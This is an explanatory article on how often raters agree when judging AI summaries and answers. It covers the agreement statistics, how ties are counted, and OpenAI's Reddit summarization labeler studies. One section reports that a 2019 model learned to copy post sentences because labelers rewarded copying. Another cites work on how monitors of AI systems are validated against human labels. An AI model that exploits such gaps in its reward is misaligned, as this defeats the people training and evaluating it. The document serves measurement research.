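# How often expert and trained raters agree on AI summaries and long-form answers

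## What an agreement rate measures

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who independently judge the same item reach the same judgment. Raters of AI-written text usually make pairwise comparisons, in which they say which of two texts is better. For example, two people might each read a post from an internet forum and two machine-written summaries of it, and they agree if they prefer the same summary. Their percentage agreement is the share of comparisons on which they give the same judgment. In many studies of AI summaries and long-form answers (answers of a paragraph or more to an open question), this figure is between 60 and 75 percent, even when the raters have training or know the subject well.

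*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on training language models to summarize Reddit posts, includes a comparison that divided its raters. In the post, a woman planning her wedding writes that her mother left when she was 14. She fears that trying on dresses will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law, and she cannot get her bridal party together. Summary A mentions both the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is a single accurate sentence about crying and offending the mother-in-law, and it leaves out everything else. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this case from ten contested ones to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is harder than the average comparison.

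### Who gives the judgments and who uses them

The seven raters were labelers, people a company hires and instructs to judge AI outputs. They need no special knowledge of the subject. Stiennon and colleagues found theirs through a freelancing platform and two labeling services, trained them on a shared set of examples, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. The researchers who run such a study judge some of the outputs themselves and set the intended standard. In this project the goal was summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments".

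A domain expert has a degree or professional practice in the subject of the text. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024), three medical doctors compared AI answers to health questions from the public. Expertise also varies within a domain. These doctors specialized in radiology and pathology, but the questions covered medicine in general.

Human comparisons train AI systems by way of a reward model, a model that learns from them to predict which output people prefer. It gives each output a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a person prefers A:

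P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Stiennon and colleagues then used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The more evenly people split between A and B, the smaller the gap between the summaries' scores. If 84 percent of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. A split of four to three gives a gap of about 0.3. However, most comparisons in the project went to a single labeler. For a post like the one about the wedding, the reward model is therefore trained on one vote, for A or B depending on who got the task.

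The same kind of judgment also serves as the standard in tests. Developers report how often people prefer a new model's output to an older one's, and they check automated judges (language models that compare outputs in place of people) by counting how often the judge agrees with a human. In *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Jha (2026) argues that if developers also validate the monitors that supervise AI systems against human agreement, a monitor's measured quality depends on which humans they hired. Jha compared paid crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, a public dataset of paired answers from six models. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, because the differences largely cancelled in the averages. Jha estimates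 a 0.86 probability that the two groups' rankings would differ with ten models. The differences do not cancel when developers train a reward model or validate a judge, because both tasks use the individual labels, although Jha tested this only for judges.

### Percentage agreement, chance agreement, kappa and alpha

To compute percentage agreement, researchers have to decide what counts as the same judgment. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers marked their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence, but the agreement figure uses only which summary they preferred. A labeler who slightly prefers one summary therefore counts as agreeing with a labeler who is certain it is better.

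Raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Chance agreement is the percentage agreement that two raters would reach by guessing, or by following only their own overall label frequencies. With two equally likely options it is one half, and with three it is one third. This makes raw percentages hard to compare across studies, as Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain in their survey of the subject. Kappa and alpha are statistics that correct for it. Most of them use one formula:

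(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The simplest version treats every option as equally likely, so chance agreement on two options is 50 percent. Agreement of 73 percent then gives (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

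The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance:

- The equal-chance form, which Artstein and Poesio call S, ignores what the raters actually did. Its weakness is that a researcher can raise the value by adding options that nobody uses, since every extra option lowers the assumed chance agreement.
- Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, two raters sort 100 items into two categories and agree on 70. One uses the categories 30 and 70 times, the other 40 and 60 times. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is about 0.35, against 0.40 for the equal-chance form.
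- Fleiss' kappa pools the labels of all raters and handles more than two of them by counting agreeing pairs. The seven raters of the wedding post form 21 pairs, of which six agree on A and three on B. Observed agreement on that post is 9 out of 21, or 43 percent.
- Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement: 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It accepts missing judgments, and it lets the researcher treat some disagreements as worse than others. When all disagreements count equally, it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

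Authors often write "kappa" without saying which version they mean. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, warns that Cohen's and Fleiss' versions are incompatible and asks authors to state which one they used.

In pairwise comparisons, the choice of coefficient usually matters little for an overall judgment (one verdict on the whole text), because A and B each win a fair share. Even in MultiPref, where labels for B outnumber labels for A by 1.78 to 1, chance agreement on two options would be only about 54 percent. The choice matters far more when raters mark a criterion (a single written requirement) as met or not met. If 95 percent of the marks fall in one category, two raters would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance.

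There is no firm rule for what value is good enough. According to Artstein, computational linguists have settled on treating values above 0.8 as reliable and accept somewhat lower values in some circumstances. With two equally likely options, a value of 0.8 requires 90 percent agreement, well above what studies of summaries usually find. The convention comes from tasks such as labeling parts of a dialogue, where written guidelines are supposed to define one correct label for each item. It is less clear that one correct answer exists when raters choose the better of two summaries.

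### Three ways to count ties

A tie is a judgment that neither text is better. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons and may choose A, B or a tie, with these results:

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 30 | 10 | 4 | 44 |
| Rater 1: B | 10 | 30 | 4 | 44 |
| Rater 1: tie | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 44 | 44 | 12 | 100 |

The raters pick the same side 60 times and opposite sides 20 times. In 16 comparisons only one of them calls a tie, and in 4 both do. Three counting rules, all in use, each give a different agreement rate for these judgments.

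| Rule | Calculation | Percentage agreement | Chance agreement | Chance-corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every comparison with a tie | 60 / 80 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Half credit when only one rater calls a tie | (60 + 4 + 8) / 100 | 72% | 51% | 0.43 |
| Exact match | (60 + 4) / 100 | 64% | 40% | 0.40 |

Correcting for chance using the raters' own label frequencies, as done here, narrows the gap between the rules but doesn't close it. Treating all options as equally likely would give exact match a higher corrected value. With three options, chance agreement would be one third, so 64 percent becomes 0.46, the same value that 73 percent yields with two options. That is too high, because these raters call a tie only 12 percent of the time, well below one third.

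Stiennon and colleagues dropped every comparison in which either rater was indifferent, and on one set of evaluations they found that labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. In *WebGPT*, a study of a model that answers questions using web searches, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave half credit when only one rater was neutral, and their labelers also agreed 73 percent of the time. Because the studies handled ties differently, the two figures measure different things. If the WebGPT labelers called ties often, their agreement on the comparisons where both took a side was probably higher than 73 percent.

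Dropping ties removes the comparisons that raters find closest. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two chatbots. The median tie rate rose to 21.1 percent among closely matched pairs, and leaving out ties made estimates of the margin between two chatbots optimistic. Dropping ties should also make agreement between two raters look higher than it is, because raters are likely to disagree most where the texts are nearly equal.

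*IRPM* (2026), a paper about reward models, justifies half credit as the score one would expect if a coin toss broke each tie. Strictly, the same argument also gives half credit when both raters call a tie, since two coin tosses match only half the time. That would lower the rate in the table above from 72 to 70 percent.

Two doctors disagree much less when one slightly prefers an answer and the other finds both equally good than when they prefer opposite answers, but an exact-match rate counts both cases as full disagreements. The doctors in Hosseini and colleagues' study could choose one answer, the other, a tie (equally good) or neither (equally bad) on six qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. Across 2,400 paired judgments, the two doctors chose opposite answers 138 times (about 6 percent). In 991 cases (about 41 percent), one doctor chose an answer and the other chose a tie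 or neither.

Ties cause more trouble when researchers combine several raters' judgments into a group verdict. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowd workers judge each comparison, so the two raters in a group often split, and researchers need a rule for turning the split into a verdict. Jha applied several rules to the same judgments on all 10,461 comparisons. When a split counted as a tie, experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 2.5 percent of comparisons. When a split counted as a win for response A if either rater had chosen it, the figure rose to 29.8 percent.

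### What a single rate can hide

Suppose that a share p of all possible raters prefers summary A on some item. Two raters drawn at random both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If raters split in the same proportion on every item, an agreement rate of 73 percent means that about 84 percent of them prefer one summary and 16 percent prefer the other, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73.

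The same 73 percent would also result if raters were unanimous on 46 percent of the items and tossed a coin on the other 54 percent. They would agree on all of the unanimous items and half of the others, which gives 46 + 27 = 73. The share of unanimous items equals the chance-corrected value from earlier, 0.46, because both calculations remove the agreement that coin tosses would produce. Many situations between these two would also give 73 percent.

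This difference affects, for example, how many labelers researchers should hire per item. If raters split 84 to 16 on every item, a vote among three matches the majority view about 93 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a single rater. If all the disagreement comes from items where opinion divides evenly, extra votes don't help, because those items have no majority view.

The highest score a reward model or an automated judge can reach also changes. A judge that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen rater 84 percent of the time if every item split 84 to 16, but only 73 percent of the time if raters were unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest. A machine can therefore match people more often than they match each other. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, annotators agreed with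 each other on 59.1 percent of the 154 pairs that more than one of them judged, while the automated judge matched 72.4 percent of 2,990 decisive human choices. By the formula above, a 71-to-29 split on every pair would produce about 59 percent agreement, and a judge that always sided with the majority would then match people about 71 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the judge's figure leaves out human ties.

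Measuring agreement separately for each kind of item can reveal differences that an average hides. Artstein describes a study in which four raters scored the coherence of replies from a conversational computer character. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 over all replies, close to the conventional threshold, and 0.794 for replies that tried to answer the question. For replies that evaded the question, about half of the material, it was 0.097, barely better than chance. The overall value was high because the raters agreed closely on which direct answers were coherent and agreed that the evasions were generally poor, even though they could not reliably agree on which evasions were better than others.

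An overall agreement figure can also hide differences between raters. In another of Artstein's examples, five people judged whether computer-written sentences matched their intended meaning, and alpha for the whole group was 0.708. Alpha for individual pairs ranged from 0.593 to 0.801, and one person tended to disagree with all the others. Artstein recommends looking into the difference but does not conclude that this person was a worse rater.

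Even a known 84-to-16 split can have more than one cause. Every rater may share the same view and slip on one item in six, or a sixth of the raters may hold a different view of what a good summary is. Measuring within-rater consistency, which is how often a rater repeats the same judgment when shown the same item again, can help tell these apart. A rater who slipped should usually correct the judgment the second time, while one who prefers complete summaries to accurate ones should repeat it. Repeated showings, or many raters on each item, are also needed to tell whether all items have the same split or some are easy and others divide judgments evenly.

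Raters can also agree often and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare them to witnesses of an event, who may all be wrong because they share a prejudice. Two labelers who skim the wedding post and miss the error in Summary A will agree that it is better.

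## OpenAI's Reddit summaries: researchers against labelers

In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model on human judgments of summaries and found that its labelers had not judged what the researchers wanted them to judge. For a second project in 2020, it changed how it taught and supervised labelers. Both projects used Reddit posts, and six of the first paper's eight authors also worked on the second. Together the papers show what happened to agreement after the change. The models are small and long out of date, but researchers have kept returning to the task. For example, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the first open reproduction of the 2020 finding that larger models gain more from training on human judgments.

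### The 2019 labelers and the model that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, then OpenAI's main language model, on several tasks, including continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. Labelers from Scale AI saw four machine-written texts at a time and picked the best. Showing four options gave the researchers more judgments from each reading of a post. They had also tried scores from 1 to 10 but dropped them because good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed.

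The instructions for summaries were short. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that was not in the post. The researchers added about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. For quality control, Scale AI had a few trusted labelers judge a large set of items and kept those on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. Freelancers therefore kept their jobs mainly by agreeing with other labelers, although Scale AI sometimes also checked their work against the researchers' judgments.

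To measure how well this had worked, the researchers drew 100 questions per task from the 5 percent that five labelers had each answered, and two researchers judged each one. Because raters chose one of four texts, they would agree 25 percent of the time by chance.

| Raters compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| Labeler and researcher | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
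| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The margins are roughly one standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. On the continuations, the labeler-researcher rate lies between the other two, as one would expect if labelers had the same aim as researchers but judged less carefully. On the summaries, it is the lowest of the three, so labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers who had set the task.

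If labelers leaned toward the same texts as researchers and were only less consistent, to the same degree on every item, the chance-corrected agreement between the groups would be the geometric mean of the values within them (the square root of their product). For the summaries, those values are 0.28 for labelers and 0.48 for researchers. Their geometric mean is 0.37, which corresponds to about 52 percent agreement, but the measured rate was 38 percent. For the continuations, the same calculation gives 47 percent, close to the measured 44. Inconsistent labeling could explain the agreement rate for the continuations, but for the summaries the two groups seem to have looked for different things.

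In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues put labeler-researcher agreement at 38 percent for continuations and 46 percent for summaries. Their appendix table, reproduced above, gives the same figures for agreement between two labelers, so the figures are probably mislabeled in one of the two places. If the table's first two rows are switched, labelers and researchers agreed on 46 percent of the summaries, about what inconsistent labeling alone would produce. In that case, these rates are no longer evidence of a separate standard.

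However, the labelers' choices in the final evaluations also suggest that they applied a different standard. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the Reddit posts 71 percent of the time. On 1,024 posts, a majority of three labelers preferred the model's summary to the one written by the post's own author 96 percent of the time. Majorities also preferred the post's first three sentences, copied verbatim, to the model's summary on 55 percent of the posts and to the author's summary on 97 percent.

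Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The imitating model often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. If this explanation is right, the labelers were following their instructions, which penalized inaccuracy and did not mention copying. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the same explanation, that the researchers had only asked labelers to ensure accuracy.

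The researchers argue that accuracy alone does not explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They concluded that there was "a mismatch between the notion of quality" they wanted the model to learn and what the labelers evaluated. A labeler who mostly looks for copied sentences can work fast, because it takes little time to check whether a sentence comes from the post. The researchers had also retrained the reward model continuously on fresh labels, so some of a poor labeler's judgments might already have gone into training by the time they identified that person.

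The paper does not test which of the two readings is correct. In both, the labelers agree with each other for a reason the researchers did not share, and the remedy is closer contact between the two groups. The researchers also attributed some of the disagreement to the difficulty of the task. A rater who can judge accuracy, grammar and coverage separately must still trade them off when every option has some flaw, which they wrote makes consistent labeling hard for honest labelers, "including the authors!"

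### What changed in 2020

For the second project, Stiennon and colleagues began by doing many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly from most to least important: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They also said that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality off against another, and that labelers would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

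The paid training for new labelers included feedback. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

In the real task, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they revealed ambiguities a labeler might overlook after reading the post. In the wedding example, Summary B mentions only crying and offending a mother-in-law, so a reader who has not seen the post cannot tell that the occasion is shopping for a dress. The labeler then read the post and marked a preference on the nine-point scale.

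Each labeler also got about 10 to 20 percent of their questions from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. Sometimes the researchers did the same comparisons themselves and measured their agreement with each labeler. Labelers could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room or during office hours, and the researchers occasionally held video calls with individual labelers to discuss disagreements. The researchers dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

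Two other changes probably mattered too. The researchers paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which gave them less reason to rush. They also collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which left time to find bad work before training on it.

### Agreement after the change

Stiennon and colleagues took their main figures from comparisons between two summaries by the same small model, which they had trained to imitate human-written summaries, because the researchers had judged more comparisons of this kind than of any other. The table lists these rates, which exclude ties, beside the 2019 rates and corrects both with the equal-chance form.

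| Raters compared | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 | 69 ± 2% | 0.37 |
| Labeler and researcher | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |

Across all the training comparisons, two labelers agreed 72 percent of the time (0.44 after correcting for chance), and a labeler and a researcher agreed an estimated 73 ± 3 percent of the time.

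These averages cover comparisons of very different difficulty. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning, and about 80 percent of the time when one came from a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries and the other from the person who wrote the post. Corrected for chance, their agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, to about 85 percent, for the most proficient on the easiest.

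Two labelers agreed least often when both summaries came from the best model, the larger one trained on human feedback. They agreed 60 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. This is probably because two summaries from a good model are both decent and differ in small ways. But when one labeler edited a summary to improve it, a second labeler who did not know which version was edited preferred the edited one about 85 percent of the time.

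An overall rate therefore depends on the mix of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' counts show that about 44 percent of their training comparisons paired a model's summary with the original poster's, and about 41 percent paired two summaries from the same model. With more pairs of the second type, the 72 percent would probably have been lower, even with the same labelers.

Where at least three labelers had judged the same comparison, combining their votes also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72 percent for a single labeler to 77 percent for the most common choice of three. Part of the disagreement therefore came from individual labelers' errors. The researchers still used single labels for most of the data because they wanted as many different comparisons as possible.

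### How much of the gain came from training labelers

Chance-corrected agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while agreement between two researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. It is more likely that the labelers had learned to judge the way the researchers did than that the second task was easier, since an easier task should have raised agreement between researchers too.

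The comparison has several weaknesses, the most basic being that correcting for chance does not make a choice among four summaries equivalent to a choice between two. With two good and two bad summaries, for example, raters might all tell good from bad but be unable to separate the two good ones or the two bad ones. If they pick the best of four, they all choose a good summary and split evenly between the two, so they agree half the time, for a corrected value of 0.33. If they judge all six possible pairs instead, they agree on the four good-bad pairs and half the time on the other two, or 83 percent overall, for a corrected value of 0.67. With one good summary and three equally bad ones, however, the four-way choice gives perfect agreement and the pairs give a corrected value of 0.50. Which format gives the higher value depends on the summaries, and no one ran both formats on the same material.

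The summaries also differed. In 2019 the researchers measured agreement on summaries from GPT-2 before it had any training on the task, and only 6 of the 30 Reddit summaries they checked were accurate. In 2020 the summaries came from a model that had already learned to summarize. The 2019 labelers had to choose one of the four options, while the 2020 figures leave out ties, which probably makes them higher. If the figures in the 2019 main text are the correct ones, the starting point was also higher, at 0.28.

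The 2020 figure for agreement between labelers and researchers may be somewhat too high. Labelers agreed with researchers more often (77 percent) than researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). That difference is within the margin of error, but 77 percent is also above the limit given by the calculation used for the 2019 data. When two groups independently judge the same items, the chance-corrected agreement between them is not expected to exceed the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. Agreement within each group was 0.46 for researchers and 0.37 for labelers, so the limit is 0.41, or about 71 percent before correction. Sampling error may explain the excess, or the researchers may have judged a different selection of pairs. The estimate for the whole training collection, 73 percent, gives a more cautious corrected value of 0.46, still far above the 2019 level.

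The 2020 labelers' judgments of copied text are better evidence that the labelers' standard had changed, because they do not rely on comparing agreement rates. In 2019, labelers preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary almost every time. Stiennon and colleagues report that in 2020, summaries that only copied from the post did poorly with their labelers. These labelers did not reject all copying, since on news articles they still preferred the first three sentences to the news site's highlights, which served as the reference summary. The researchers examined the 20 strongest cases out of 143 and concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. In 13 of the 20, the highlights had left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. The 2019 labelers may have had similar grounds for some of their choices, but nobody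 examined those choices in the same way.

The 2020 results don't show which part of the new procedure contributed most to the gain, because the researchers introduced the feedback, the reading without the post, the hourly pay and the batches at the same time. Besides teaching the labelers, they hired and kept people who agreed with the researchers' judgments. This selection alone would raise labeler-researcher agreement even if no labeler learned anything. Higher agreement also means only that labelers matched these particular researchers, which was the project's stated goal. It doesn't establish whether other readers would want the same summaries.

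### Ninety-five percent after discussion

Stiennon and colleagues also report that researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time "in cases where we discussed the comparisons with each other". Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.90, far above any other figure in either paper. Stiennon and colleagues do not say how many comparisons the researchers discussed, how they chose them, or whether each researcher wrote down a judgment before the discussion.

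One explanation is that discussion helps people notice what they had missed. A researcher who preferred Summary A of the wedding post might switch after a colleague points out that the woman never doubts whether to try on dresses. Anyone can check this against the post, so the resulting agreement is better informed. If most disagreements are like this, 95 percent is closer to how often their judgments really match, and 73 percent mostly reflects hurried reading.

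Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, caution that in psychological studies, groups that reach agreement through discussion do not necessarily judge better than their members did before, because people want to conform. They cite a 1936 work by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who asked people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light had moved. The light did not move, yet people who gave their estimates in groups converged on a common answer. If researchers conform in the same way, one who thinks that coverage matters more than a small inaccuracy may give way to a more confident colleague even though no new fact has come up.

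The published figures do not settle the question, and the wedding post shows why both explanations are plausible. Discussion can establish that Summary A contains an error, but not how much coverage is worth giving up to avoid it. To test the explanations, the researchers could judge the same comparisons again alone, some weeks later, and then judge new ones they had not discussed. If discussion had given them a common standard, agreement on the new comparisons should rise. The researchers had already discussed their disagreements while preparing the 2020 instructions, and their independent agreement was still about 73 percent, no better after correction for chance than in 2019. This hints that agreement would not rise much, but the evidence is indirect and, because the two tasks differed, weak.

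The 95 percent agreement rate is not comparable to the other rates because the researchers reached it after discussion, so their judgments were no longer independent. When they judged separately, they agreed 73 percent of the time.

Hagendorff and Fabi also cite the independent rates, 60 percent for 2019 and 73 percent for 2020, as evidence that researchers do not necessarily agree on how to judge summaries. They don't mention that the first rate comes from a choice among four options and the second from a choice between two. Corrected for chance, the two rates are almost the same. Both are below 0.5, so the conclusion still holds.

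They propose training the experts first. Researchers would agree on explicit criteria (the paper suggests accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency) and hand-pick experts to provide the reference judgments. The experts' labels would become the baseline only once their agreement with each other passed a threshold. Labelers would then have to rate at least ten practice items adequately before starting, including deliberately tricky ones such as wordy summaries or ones copied from the text. The paper contains no experiment and gives no value for the threshold. Their own objection also applies to the proposal, because feedback on practice items teaches labelers what the experts want to hear, and experts who train until they agree closely enough to pass may do so partly by conforming.

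### Low-agreement data in training

Removing doubtful labels did not improve the reward model, though it should have if disagreement were mostly careless labeling. Stiennon and colleagues tried this in two ways. For each labeler, they calculated the confidence level above which they expected that person's labels to match the researchers' labels 80 percent of the time, and they tested training without the labels below it. Those labels were less useful than the confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers who agreed less with the researchers did not help either. The researchers do not report how large these effects were.

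One reason may be that errors in different directions partly cancel over tens of thousands of comparisons. The larger of the two main reward models matched researchers' choices on the small model's summaries 78 percent of the time, about as often as a single labeler did. Discarding labels also shrinks the training set, and doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

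In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023), both at Google, looked at agreement on each comparison instead of the reliability of each labeler. They used the 2020 dataset and kept only comparisons that more than one person had judged. Agreement ranged from an even split to unanimity. Two summaries of a post about planning a road trip across the United States each received 11 votes, while one summary of a post about dating a married man received all 22.

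They then built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. The first contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, the second those with the lowest, the third a balanced spread of agreement levels, and the fourth a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The balanced set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst.

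OpenAI also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries from another dataset, using rank correlation. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Each figure below comes from the most accurate version of the reward model.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
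| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement model was best at judging consistency (whether a summary matches the facts of its source). The balanced model was best at judging coherence and relevance (whether a summary selects the important content). Gooding and Mansoor attribute this to how much the two summaries in a pair differ in quality. When one summary is obviously worse, raters agree, but a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. Pairs closer in quality contain finer distinctions, and raters disagree on them more often.

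This fits with what the OpenAI researchers found when they filtered their labels. Comparisons that divide raters are poor training material on their own, since an 11-to-11 split doesn't show which summary is better. Comparisons with less than full agreement seem to help when mixed with clearer ones. However, the authors acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the balanced set, so the differences between those two models are hard to attribute to agreement.

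Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarizing model. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The balanced set again did best and the low-agreement set worst. The high-agreement set did not improve scores on two of the three ROUGE measures. These results are weaker evidence because ROUGE predicts human preferences poorly. In the 2020 study, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57 percent of the time on summaries from the models trained to imitate human ones, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

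## Summaries of news, books and medical records

OpenAI's labelers gave one verdict on each pair of short summaries. When researchers study summaries of news articles, scientific papers or patient records, their raters often score each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities or check its facts one at a time. These researchers mostly report Krippendorff's alpha instead of percentage agreement, because alpha can account for how far apart two scores are.

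### Crowd workers and experts on four qualities

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of the summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and three experts who had written research on summarization rated each summary. They scored its coherence (whether the sentences form a connected account), consistency with the article, fluency (whether each sentence is well written) and relevance (whether the content is well chosen).

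The experts at first agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. After a second round, in which the experts reconsidered some of their scores, their alpha rose to 0.71.

In that round, if one expert's score was more than two points from a colleague's and the other two experts were within a point of each other, the first expert rechecked the score. If scores were that far apart but no single expert stood out, all three looked again. They could see each other's first-round scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull the experts toward the average, but they encouraged them to remain critical and discuss contested cases.

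Alpha rises sharply when experts revise only their largest disagreements, because this version of alpha weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the scores. Suppose three experts give a summary 5, 5 and 2. The squared gaps between them are 0, 9 and 9, for a total of 18. If the third expert changes the 2 to a 4, the total drops to 2. Some of the scores they changed were surely plain mistakes, which the revision round was meant to catch. But the experts reached 0.71 only after seeing each other's scores, much as OpenAI's researchers reached 95 percent agreement after discussion. When the experts scored independently, alpha was 0.41.

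The crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well, but hardly at all with the experts. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero. Three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover show the difference:

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
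|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Muddles who fell and what filmed it | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats words and phrases | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts lowered only the score for the quality that was flawed. The crowd workers gave all three summaries middling scores on both qualities, and they marked the repetitive summary down for consistency even though its facts were right. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that crowd workers formed an overall impression and let it affect every score. If so, the crowd workers' alpha of 0.49 partly measures agreement on overall impressions rather than on the four qualities in the instructions.

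*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of automated judges, reports agreement in the same dataset separately for each quality rated. Alpha among the experts was 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Between experts and crowd workers, it was at most 0.25. These figures presumably use the second-round scores, so the gap between consistency and relevance remained after a procedure designed to remove large disagreements. Raters can check consistency against the article, but to judge relevance they must first decide which parts of the article matter.

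### Personal preferences between two good summaries

Even raters who passed a screening test may hardly agree when both summaries are good. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize 100 news articles in about 50 words each. They compared these with summaries of similar length by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The writers mostly paraphrased, and the passages they copied from an article averaged 2.1 words, compared with 12.1 for the model.

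Six raters, one of whom had also written summaries for the study, judged the same 100 pairs. They said which summary was better overall and which contained more information, and they could call the two equally good. Alpha was 0.32 for information and 0.07 for overall preference. If every rater had picked a side, 0.07 would correspond to about 54 percent agreement, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Screening may explain part of the gap between the two questions, because the researchers rejected applicants whose answers about information differed significantly from their own but did not screen on overall preference.

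As a group, the raters liked the model's and the writers' summaries equally. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to taste, and say each rater has a "varying and stable preference" for the model or the writers. The raters did differ from one another, but Zhang and colleagues report no test in which raters judged the same pairs twice, so they are assuming that the preferences are stable. Their main example is a rater who had also written summaries. This rater paraphrased when writing but preferred the model's summaries, which copied more, 57 percent of the time. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so a rater with no preference could easily produce that figure.

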